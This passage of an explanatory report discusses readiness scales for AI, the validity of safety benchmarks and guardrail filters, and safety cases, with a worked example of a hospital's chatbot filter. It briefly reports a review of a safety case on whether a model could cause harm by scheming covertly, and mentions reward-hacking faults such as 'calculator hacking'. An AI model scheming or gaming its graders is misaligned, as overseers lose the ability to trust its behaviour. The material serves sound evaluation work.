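| 5 | A component works | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A model or prototype of the system works | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the system works | Operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | Tests and demonstrations |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real missions | Operational environment |

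A relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber for a spacecraft part, reproduces the conditions that matter most. The operational environment is where the system will do its job. For the vision system of a driverless campus shuttle, the laboratory might be a set of recorded images, the relevant environment a closed course with dummy pedestrians, and the operational environment the campus roads with students on them.

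### The version for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, adapted the scale because software teams often take a ready-made model, train it further on their own data and deploy it straight away. Their levels run from 0 to 9:

- At levels 0 to 2, researchers work out an idea and its mathematics (0), run small experiments on sample or synthetic data (1), and test the method on benchmarks or in simulation against written requirements (2).
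- At levels 3 to 5, engineers write sounder code (3), try the method on real data from possible uses (4), and make it part of a larger application as product staff begin to take over (5).
- At levels 6 to 8, the team brings the code up to product standard and checks its robustness to distribution shift (6). It then connects the software to existing systems and tests critical scenarios (7), and tries the final version through shadow running or gradual release (8).
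- At level 9, the system is in use, and the team monitors it for changes in data and performance.

Each level ends with a review. The head of the research team is the only reviewer at level 0, but by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. At each review, the reviewers go through an ethics checklist and either pass the technology or list the work it still needs. Each requirement has a risk score, which is the chance of failure multiplied by the component's value on a scale from 1 to 10. This resembles f(s) × c(s) in the formula for the gap between test and deployment, with a rough score in place of measured harm.

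The technology is accompanied by a TRL Card, which names the owners and reviewers and gives the versions of the code, model and data. The card also records details that developers usually don't write down, such as their assumptions, biases in the data and awkward cases. A card for SMIRK's monitor would have recorded that the pedestrians in its training data wore only casual clothes and suits, which might have led a reviewer to ask about road workers.

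Lavin and colleagues expect technologies to move down the scale as well as up, and call the moves down switchbacks. For example, a team may discover that its vision algorithm works only with a more expensive camera than the product will have. The algorithm then drops from level 6 to level 3, and the team tests it again with the cheaper camera. Other switchbacks are planned from the start. A technology at level 4 can go back to level 2 for more research, and a deployed system has to go back whenever the team changes it. The paper is inconsistent about how far back a changed system must go, giving level 7 or earlier in one place and level 4 in another.

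One of the paper's use cases is an anomaly detector that, like SMIRK's monitor, flags unusual images. It began at level 0 as theory about a curved geometry that arranges unlabelled data into a hierarchy. At level 2, the team made synthetic images to isolate particular features, and the results suggested that the method could find unusual images. Between levels 3 and 5, the team chose two uses, examining brain tissue for cancer and finding defects in metal surfaces. Reviews also led the team to require confidence scores and a role for human experts.

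The two versions then developed separately. Researchers did more work on data processing for the medical version, and a pharmaceutical company later took it over to integrate into its own software. The factory version was deployed, but differences between sites upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the team added a check for this to its automated tests.

The account gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how well either version worked. Some of the paper's authors also worked on the projects, and the authors don't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use the scale. They call the approach "proven", which is too strong given this evidence. They also describe it as a pilot's checklist and not an autopilot, which fits the evidence better.

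### Human readiness levels

A technology can work well and still be unready for the people who have to operate and maintain it. Human readiness levels, which became a US standard in 2021, rate this kind of readiness on a separate nine-level scale. Yalim and Handley (2025) explain in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* that levels 1 to 3 establish what people need and can do. Levels 4 to 6 test designs, with the final tests in a realistic simulator or the actual setting. Levels 7 to 9 require representative users and real operations, and level 9 also requires continued monitoring of how people perform with the system.

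Yalim and Handley give each maturity level a technical and a social test for AI systems. Their example is a model that helps engineers and managers decide which maintenance jobs are most urgent. To pass level 1, the team must identify the records the model will read, and study staff roles and how staff interpret those records. At level 4, the model must reach its performance targets, and staff try part of the job with an early prototype.

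Penda Health's AI Consult in Nairobi shows why the human scale is useful. The first version gave mostly good advice in working clinics, so on the technical evidence alone it might have reached level 7 or higher. But clinicians often skipped it or ignored its advice, so it would not have passed human readiness level 7, which requires a fully tested design.

### Cummings on driverless cars

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that companies were presenting AI as more mature than it was. She put driverless cars at level 6 (demonstrated in a relevant environment) rather than level 7 (demonstrated in a realistic one) because, although they had performed impressively in Arizona and California, they could not reliably handle rain, snow, low sun or faded lane markings. Their design hadn't settled either, as manufacturers were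 still changing the laser sensors. Each change meant recalibrating and retraining the software that combined the sensors' data.

NASA's definitions don't mention software, which Cummings thinks makes immature code easy to overlook. Versions of Boeing's 737 had flown for over fifty years when the company gave the 737 MAX new control software. She estimates this software was at level 5 or 6. A system is only as mature as its least mature part, so the older versions' level 9 should not have carried over to the new aircraft.

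Cummings cites the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) as evidence that rating errors are costly. The GAO examined military technologies that programmes had treated as level 7 when they were really at level 6, and found that 60% of the growth in those programmes' costs came after production began. Cummings then asks whether carmakers could survive cost growth of 60% or more, but the GAO's figure is a share of the growth, not its size. If a programme's costs rise by 10% in total, 60% of that rise is only 6% of the original cost.

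Waymo's crash record since then makes Cummings's rating out of date for some driverless taxis. Cummings (2025), in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, returned to the subject with California crash data from 2022 and 2023, which predates most of Waymo's driverless miles. Waymo's record also weakens her broader claim that machine learning can't use context well enough to work in safety-critical systems without substantial human oversight.

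The distinction between relevant and realistic environments is still useful. Waymo has had trouble with freeway construction sites, so the same car can be at level 9 on Phoenix's surface streets and at a lower level on the city's freeways.

### Objections and replies

A level means little without a stated setting. Cummings rated driverless cars for service in all weather because she thought a broad market would require it. Someone rating a driverless taxi that stays on dry streets in Phoenix could reasonably have given it a higher level. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) rate a technology at the breadth its developers claim. If the only evidence comes from Phoenix, a car whose developers claim it can drive anywhere gets a lower level than one whose developers claim only Phoenix. This works when the claim is precise, and developers can make it precise by specifying an operational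 design domain.

A retrained model is partly a new technology, so its old level may no longer apply. Lavin and colleagues' switchbacks address this well in principle, but sending a chatbot back to level 4 after every change to its hidden instructions would be impractical. The amount of retesting should depend on the change. Rerunning the test cases may be enough when a bank rewords its assistant's instructions. If the bank switches to another company's model, it should also test its investigators again, because the new model may make mistakes that are harder to notice.

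A single number can also hide weak parts. Averaging would make this worse, so Vasquez and colleagues take the minimum:

level = min(e, c₁, …, c₆, r)

Here e is the level that the test environment supports. The six values of c are caps for weaknesses in areas such as data quality, legal rights to the data and the definition of the task. Each cap is 9 if there is no stated weakness, and 6 or 4 if there is one. The value of r is 7 for a regulated use without certification and 9 otherwise. In one example, tests on real data supported level 5 for a student's tomato detector, but the student admitted in the thesis that some classes of image were much more common than others in those data. This set the cap for data quality to 4, so the detector's level was 4.

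The minimum rating prevents a strong part from making up for a weak one, but it doesn't show which part is weak, so an assessor should publish the separate ratings too. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review, reports six other properties beside each level, including whether anyone tested the model on outside data. Separate ratings can still miss problems that arise when parts are combined. In the train study, a safety shield and a certificate checker together did worse than the shield alone. Assessors should therefore treat a new combination as a new component, however mature its parts are.

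Developers often rate their own methods and benefit from a high rating. Prometheus-X's *ALT-AI Technology Readiness Level Assessment* (2024), for instance, gives level 5 to version 0.1.0 of a trustworthy-AI component from its own project. The reviewers in Lavin and colleagues' process are also mostly insiders. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review of medical research, used a stricter procedure. Two people rated each study independently, used only what it explicitly reported, and chose the lower level when the evidence was inconclusive. The drawback is that outsiders can rate only what developers publish.

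Language models could make outside ratings cheaper, but they aren't reliable enough yet. Vasquez and colleagues describe an earlier assistant that matched the experts' level for four of eight prototypes and came within one level for another three. An error of one level is serious if it turns a 6 into a 7. Their own system splits the work among several language-model assessors and computes the minimum with ordinary code. They tested it and three simpler set-ups on ten graduate theses, and the average level ranged from 4.5 to 6.2 depending on the set-up. The most generous set-up gave level 7 to a thesis whose real-world test had reconstructed a single object. No experts had rated the theses, so the experiment shows that the set-ups disagree but not which was most accurate.

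Human assessors who use different scales would disagree too. Shadow running is evidence for level 5 in the brain-stimulation review, level 7 in Vasquez and colleagues, and level 8 in Lavin and colleagues. A buyer who compares two products by their levels should first check that both suppliers used the same scale.

### Scales from 2025 and 2026

Most recent scales rate whole AI systems, but some rate other things, such as prompts in Guinard's (2026) *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL) & Prompt Readiness Score (PRS)*. *AgentStripes* (2026) is closer to a scale for safety methods because it rates the safeguards in one fixed release of an AI agent. For level 1, the release must run, have a documented purpose and clear tool interfaces, and protect secrets such as passwords. Level 3 requires a demonstration of every safety behaviour on its list, and level 5 requires stronger evidence for each.

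These scales differ in an important way in how they treat missing information. *AgentStripes* gives no credit for a safeguard that the evidence doesn't show, so its levels are lower bounds. Vasquez and colleagues cap the level only if a weakness appears in the description, so the student who mentioned the unbalanced tomato data lost a level that a less candid student would have kept. The *AgentStripes* rule is better for safety decisions, although it will underrate a company that keeps good evidence private.

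*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written plans for controlling dangerous capabilities. One criterion is whether a plan gives evidence that its safeguards against misalignment would be sufficient. One company scored 50% on this because it listed only potential checks and didn't cover the "Critical" case. These scores are useful for comparing commitments, but a company could write an excellent plan for a safeguard that doesn't work.

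*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), written for the military, adds checks on alignment, governance, data and whether confidence in the system is justified. Checks like these can greatly change a rating. Vasquez and colleagues describe a related defence scale on which commercially mature systems, rated 9 on NASA's scale, scored as low as 1.

*Maturity*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States, reduces the scale to six categories and groups levels 6, 7 and 8 as "Prototype". The shorter scale is easier to remember, but it hides the boundary between levels 6 and 7 that Cummings considers so important.

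### Two safety methods rated

The ratings below are illustrative and unofficial. They use Vasquez and colleagues' scale because its rules are explicit. Level 4 requires parts that work together in a controlled environment, and level 5 requires tests on real, representative data. At level 6, the method works within a larger process and people outside the research team have seen it demonstrated. Level 7 requires a working prototype in the operational environment. Level 8 requires a complete system that has met all its requirements, and level 9 adds sustained, monitored operation.

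| Method and setting | Level | Evidence | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK's monitor, for braking on real country roads | 4 | 208,884 simulated images, and 38 driving scenarios with the detector, radar and brake connected | Tests on real road footage that includes road workers, with misses counted separately for each kind of clothing |
| Replay, for common faults in ChatGPT conversations | 7 | Forecasts for GPT-5.4 recorded before its release and later compared with real rates | Accuracy limits set in advance for every fault and met over several releases, with people checking the graders |
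| Replay, for coding agents with tools | 5 | About 120,000 real tasks at OpenAI, with rates close to the real ones when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks | Forecasts for a new model, compared with its later behaviour |
| Replay, for the imaginary bank's case files | 1 | A proposal, with no experiment | A replay of old files, with the predicted error rate checked against the real one |

The monitor's level depends heavily on the stated setting. For use in SMIRK's simulator, the same tests would count as operational evidence and could support a much higher level. For use in a real car, the monitor can't get past level 4 without real data, however many more simulated images it processes. Lavin and colleagues' factory detector does a similar job and reached deployment, but that doesn't raise the monitor's level, because Vasquez and colleagues don't count one system's maturity toward another's.

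The 7 for replay in ChatGPT is the most debatable rating. OpenAI ran the method on real conversations around real releases, which fits the definition of a prototype in its operational environment. But little public evidence shows how the forecasts affected a decision to release a model, so a cautious assessor could give it a 6. An 8 would be hard to justify because the forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. OpenAI has also since changed the software that generated the test answers, and the new version needs its own comparison with real use.

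These levels don't rank the methods by how well they work. Replay has a higher level than the monitor, but its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, while the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid. The brain-stimulation review likewise treats its levels as independent of scientific quality. ITEC's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a conference talk, warns that decision makers and developers struggle to interpret readiness levels as signs of trust. A buyer should ask for the test results along with the level.

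Both methods also need a human readiness level. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, the driver has to decide whether to brake, but no driver took part in the published tests. The monitor therefore can't reach human readiness level 5, which requires an evaluation of how people use a prototype. Its developers could seat drivers in a simulator, have the monitor wrongly reject a pedestrian, and measure how many drivers brake in time. For replay, OpenAI could give release managers past forecasts, some badly wrong, and see whether they ask for more tests before approving the model.

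## Judging whether a result applies to a given use case

Epic's first sepsis alarm would probably have earned a high readiness level because hundreds of hospitals were using it, yet it missed most septic patients at the University of Michigan. A hospital needs to know both the level and whether the evidence behind it covers the hospital's own patients. Conversely, a bank may have more reason to trust a new method it has tested on 600 of its own case files than a well-established one that nobody has tried on case files.

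A good result sometimes doesn't carry over because the test measured the wrong thing, which is a failure of construct validity. Other results lack external validity because the test measured the right thing, but in conditions too different from the buyer's.

### Construct validity: the HarmBench score

HELM Safety, a Stanford University ranking of language models, averages five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether any part of it measures a single property, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five benchmarks seem designed to measure this. On three of them, almost every model now passes almost every item, so the scores barely distinguish the models. That left HarmBench, which has 398 usable items: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 requests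 to reproduce copyrighted text.

The researchers used a method from the study of school exams:

chance that a model passes an item = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If HarmBench measures one property, a single θ for each of the 81 models should predict the results well. The team hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best version with one θ per model had an average error of 0.322. A version with three, one for each kind of request, averaged 0.258 and had the lower error in all five repeats.

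Copyright requests stood out most. A model's tendency to refuse direct requests correlated at 0.79 with its tendency to refuse requests set in scenarios, but at only 0.45 with its tendency to refuse copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues explain this by saying that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

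A quarter of the items concern copyright, so a model that improved from 50% to 90% on them would gain ten points overall even if it refused no more questions about poison than before. Combining the three kinds of items into one score also affects comparisons between companies. When the team matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall score, the two companies' models still differed on 13 items, but that number fell to one when the team scored each kind separately. Real differences in particular areas are still possible. Two language models judged all the answers, and other judges might have produced a different pattern.

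The HarmBench score still has uses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that three benchmarks for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently, but doesn't treat this as proof that any of them is invalid, because they test different behaviours. On this view, a score is valid or invalid only for a particular use. A hospital choosing a model to answer questions about medicines should therefore look at the items on medicines and ignore the overall ranking.

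### External validity: filters and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters that try to block harmful requests before they reach a language model. The filter with the best overall accuracy correctly classified about nine in ten prompts from public sources, but only about one in three of the 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the filters' training data included some of the public prompts.

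The size of that drop is uncertain because the new prompts were harder as well as new. Nearly all of them were harmful, and many posed as business or research requests, whereas the public set seems to have included hundreds of harmless conversations. Still, every filter did worse on the new prompts, though one lost only 6.5 percentage points, so a buyer can't correct the published scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

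The subject matter also affects how well a filter works. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 filters in eight domains and found that they specialise. A filter that did well on private messages usually did well on other parts of social media, but not necessarily in other domains.

A flaw can make a test's result wrong or only limit where it applies, depending on what the score is meant to show. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on how much text an agent may produce. If the score is meant to show what the agent can do, a tight limit makes it wrong. If the score describes the agent with that limit, it may be right, but it won't apply to a company that sets a different limit.

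### What five benchmark developers said

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects including mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry and one in academia. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026.

The developers thought that safety benchmarks should measure progress, compare models and hold companies accountable. One suggested that benchmarks could also help put government rules into practice. But the developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways. One had published a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and never found out whether another company adopted it. Those in industry described using red teaming, user logs and feedback for their own safety decisions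 instead of relying on published benchmarks. One suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for publicity.

Getting raters to agree on what counts as harmful was difficult. The developer who worked on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree, despite training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another developer saw this disagreement as a barrier, because a measure that changes with the rater can't be valid. A third thought the disagreement partly reflects real differences of opinion, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes.

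Both views can be right, and a hospital can check which one fits its case. If two pharmacists disagree because the instructions are vague, clearer instructions should help. If they still disagree with clearer instructions, the hospital has to decide whose judgement its chatbot should follow. A published score may be based on someone else's judgement.

The developers knew that their benchmarks could become outdated. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which older prompts would not cover. The group worried more about leaks, because models may learn the answers once a prompt is public. One developer gives each dataset an estimated expiry date and regularly updates his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, because it costs too much and they get little feedback or new data.

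Five interviews can show that these views exist, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, four out of five developers leaving their benchmarks unchanged would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and relied on self-reports. Three of the researchers also worked on the HarmBench audit, so the two studies are not independent criticisms of safety benchmarks.

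### Two proposals for evidence from real use

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), at Virginia State University, aims to study how people use AI products and share the results among many organisations. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes its two main parts. In a "testing sandbox", large online panels do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what happened, including when they ignored the answer or gave up. Scripted chatbots run the same scenarios so that evaluators can see where automated tests and people give different results. A "metrics hub" then turns the records into indicators, such as how much rework a system causes and whether some groups need more effort to get the same result.

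Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure utility, which they define as a change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability here covers several measures, such as the quality of decisions and how much people remember. "Before" can mean the time before somebody first used the system, or what the same person can do without help today. The choice of baseline can change the result. For example, a junior programmer may work faster with an assistant than without it, but after six months be worse at programming alone than before they started using it.

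The method has four stages. Evaluators list the people affected and their goals, choose measures for each goal, predict how the system might help or harm each group, and then follow the groups over time. In the paper's invented example, a coding assistant helps senior engineers but harms junior engineers and security reviews, and a single average would hide those harms.

For the pharmacy chatbot, a FRAME panel might reveal that many people stop reading before they reach the warning about alcohol. A utility study would compare how many patients take the right dose in two groups, one using the chatbot and one with only the leaflet. That comparison makes the utility study better evidence for deciding whether to buy the chatbot. The panel would be better at showing what to fix, and organisations could share its cost.

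Neither proposal includes trial results. FRAME's panels work on recreated tasks and don't use an organisation's own data, so a hospital would still have to check whether the panel resembles its patients. Sponsors pay for FRAME's studies, although Schwartz and Waters say sponsors won't control its methods or what it publishes. Mondal and Bhardwaj support their case with 28 AI systems, including Epic's sepsis alarm, but because they collected examples of a problem, their list can't show how often good benchmark scores mislead buyers. They suggest using simulated users to save time, provided that evaluators first check the simulations against real data. This check matters because the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did poorly at predicting which scenarios real people would get wrong.

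### The case for standard benchmarks

Benchmarks cost little to run, are easy to repeat, and let buyers compare products directly. A hospital could run a thousand prompts through ten filters in a day and repeat the test after every update. The Oxford trial took about three months, and by the time its results appeared, developers had replaced the models it tested. Field studies also differ from one another in their participants and tasks, so a hospital can't easily choose between two products by comparing a study of each.

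A poor benchmark result can also make a field study unnecessary. If a filter misses plainly worded requests for help with a poisoning, the hospital can reject it without recruiting patients for a study. Mondal and Bhardwaj themselves accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking abilities when little is at stake and for making quick improvements.

They answer the objection about cost by pointing out that harm in deployment costs much more. This is convincing only if a utility study would have prevented the harm, which their examples don't show. Their reply to people who want better benchmarks instead is stronger. In one of their cases, an algorithm targeted insurers' costs instead of patients' needs, and it left out Black patients who should have been enrolled. A harder test of cost would still not have measured need.

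A reasonable compromise is to use benchmarks to reject weak products and compare versions, then collect evidence from the intended setting before relying on the remaining candidate.

### How a safety case carries a result into a use case

A safety case makes explicit the step from a test result to a conclusion about use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain the usual structure, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a filter on the pharmacy chatbot, a simple case could look like this:

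- **Claim:** the filter stops at least 90% of dangerous requests to this hospital's chatbot.
- **Evidence:** in the vendor's test, the filter stopped 96% of harmful requests.
- **Argument:** a filter that stopped 96% in the test will stop at least 90% at the hospital, because the requests are similar.
- **Assumptions:** the hospital's users ask for similar things in similar words, the vendor and the hospital agree on what is dangerous, and the product contains the version the vendor tested.

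The claim can be false even if all the evidence is correct, because the argument also depends on its assumptions. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. One defeater here is that the vendor's test contained hardly any questions about medicines.

Such cases are harder to maintain for AI products. Lee and colleagues point out that an organisation's product often depends on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The hospital's case would then describe the product as it was before the update.

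### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company argued that to cause such harm, the model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as covertly as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

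Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed the published argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the company for publishing the case and for setting out the argument clearly, but found that it lacked much of what an outsider would need:

- Its purpose was unclear, including whether the company had used it to decide on deployment.
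- It didn't define "severe harm".
- It didn't say whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- It covered "internal deployment" without explaining which staff would use the model, for what, or under what supervision.
- It came without a full analysis of the hazards.
- It didn't say how long the conclusion would remain valid, or what would end it.

The reviewers also found that the tests moderately supported the conclusion that the model did badly on the company's own tasks. But they found only weak support for the conclusion that it would lack the same abilities in deployment, because the tests' external validity was weak.

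The theory behind the tests has also been questioned. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, although nobody had acted covertly. The incident shows that one change can cause enormous damage under ordinary supervision. It is weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur would still have to get the change approved.

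The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with the company, so some of the missing material may exist internally. They also applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research exercise. They say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### A procedure, applied to a hospital filter

A buyer can do a smaller version of this work in five steps:

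1. State the claim.
2. List the assumptions behind the published result.
3. Check each assumption against the use case.
4. Collect new evidence where an assumption fails.
5. Narrow the claim where no evidence exists.

Suppose the hospital wants a filter for its pharmacy chatbot, which answers questions from adults who have just left the hospital. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The vendor reports that its filter blocked 96% of 1,000 harmful requests and 2% of 1,000 harmless ones.

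The claim to evaluate is that the filter meets the hospital's targets of stopping at least 90% of requests for help harming someone with medicines and no more than 3% of genuine questions.

The hospital lists the assumptions and checks them by asking the vendor for the individual test items and comparing those items with past questions to its pharmacy phone line.

| Assumption | What the hospital finds | Does it hold? |
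|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the test resemble those at the hospital | Only 100 of the 1,000 concern medicines or poisons | No |
| Harmless requests in the test resemble patients' questions | Most concern travel, cooking and homework | No |
| Stopping a dangerous message is the right response | A patient who has taken too many tablets needs urgent help | Not always |
| Users write in English | One patient in ten uses another language | Not always |
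| People ask once | The vendor didn't test repeated attempts | Unknown |
| The hospital would get the version that the vendor tested | The version number and settings match | Yes |

The vendor's results by subject explain much of the problem. The filter stopped 594 of 600 requests about weapons and hacking, 288 of 300 involving harassment, and 78 of 100 about medicines and poisons. The combined rate is 96%, but the hospital's is closer to 78%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting results by how common each kind of request is in real use. Otherwise, the same refusal rate on two subjects can hide a tenfold difference in how often people receive harmful content. Weighting by frequency doesn't account for severity, so the hospital should still examine the worst of the 22 missed requests one by one.

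Published research gives the hospital another reason not to rely on general safety scores. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to 15 language models. One general-purpose model gave unsafe content in 1.6% of its answers, while a medical model built from the same family did so in 61.2%. The team also tested four filters, which prevented some failures but were poor at giving people safe help. The hospital could ask for access to the queries, but it would have to reweight them too, because the set contains as many about illegal organ harvesting as about drug interactions.

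To collect new evidence, pharmacists write 300 dangerous requests in the words a patient or relative might use, and the hospital takes 1,000 genuine questions from the telephone line. The filter stops 222 of the dangerous requests (74%) and 80 of the genuine questions (8%), so it fails both parts of the claim.

The hospital then makes the filter stricter and tests it on fresh sets of the same size, because the new setting was chosen using the original sets and would score too well on them. The filter now stops 282 of 300 dangerous requests, or 94%, with a plausible range of about 91% to 96%. But it also stops 150 of the 1,000 genuine questions, or 15%. Dangerous requests are rare in real use, so nearly everyone the filter stops will be an ordinary patient.

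Refusing to answer 15% of patients' questions would be unacceptable, so the hospital sends the blocked questions to a pharmacist. With 200 questions coming in daily, the pharmacy gets about 30 extra questions a day. The pharmacist goes home at six, so the hospital has to pay someone to answer in the evening. Messages that suggest an overdose need a separate rule that gives the emergency number immediately. That rule needs its own test, because the vendor's benchmark would have counted simply refusing such a message as a success.

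The hospital has nobody who can write realistic tests in the other languages its patients use, and it hasn't tested the filter against people who keep rewording a request. It therefore claims only that this version of the filter stops about 94% of single dangerous requests like those the pharmacists wrote, and sends about 15% of genuine questions to a person. The claim covers only questions in English from adults discharged from this hospital.

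Narrowing the claim protects people only if the hospital also restricts how the chatbot is used. The chatbot has to pass questions in languages the claim doesn't cover to a person, and lock after several blocked requests. The claim no longer applies once the vendor changes the filter or the hospital opens the chatbot to new groups, such as parents asking about children's doses.

The hospital can still overlook an assumption. People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system in the DeepMind case was not safe to deploy. The hospital could likewise ask a nurse outside the project to look for what is missing from the table. She might point out that some patients share a phone with their teenage children, so not every question comes from an adult.
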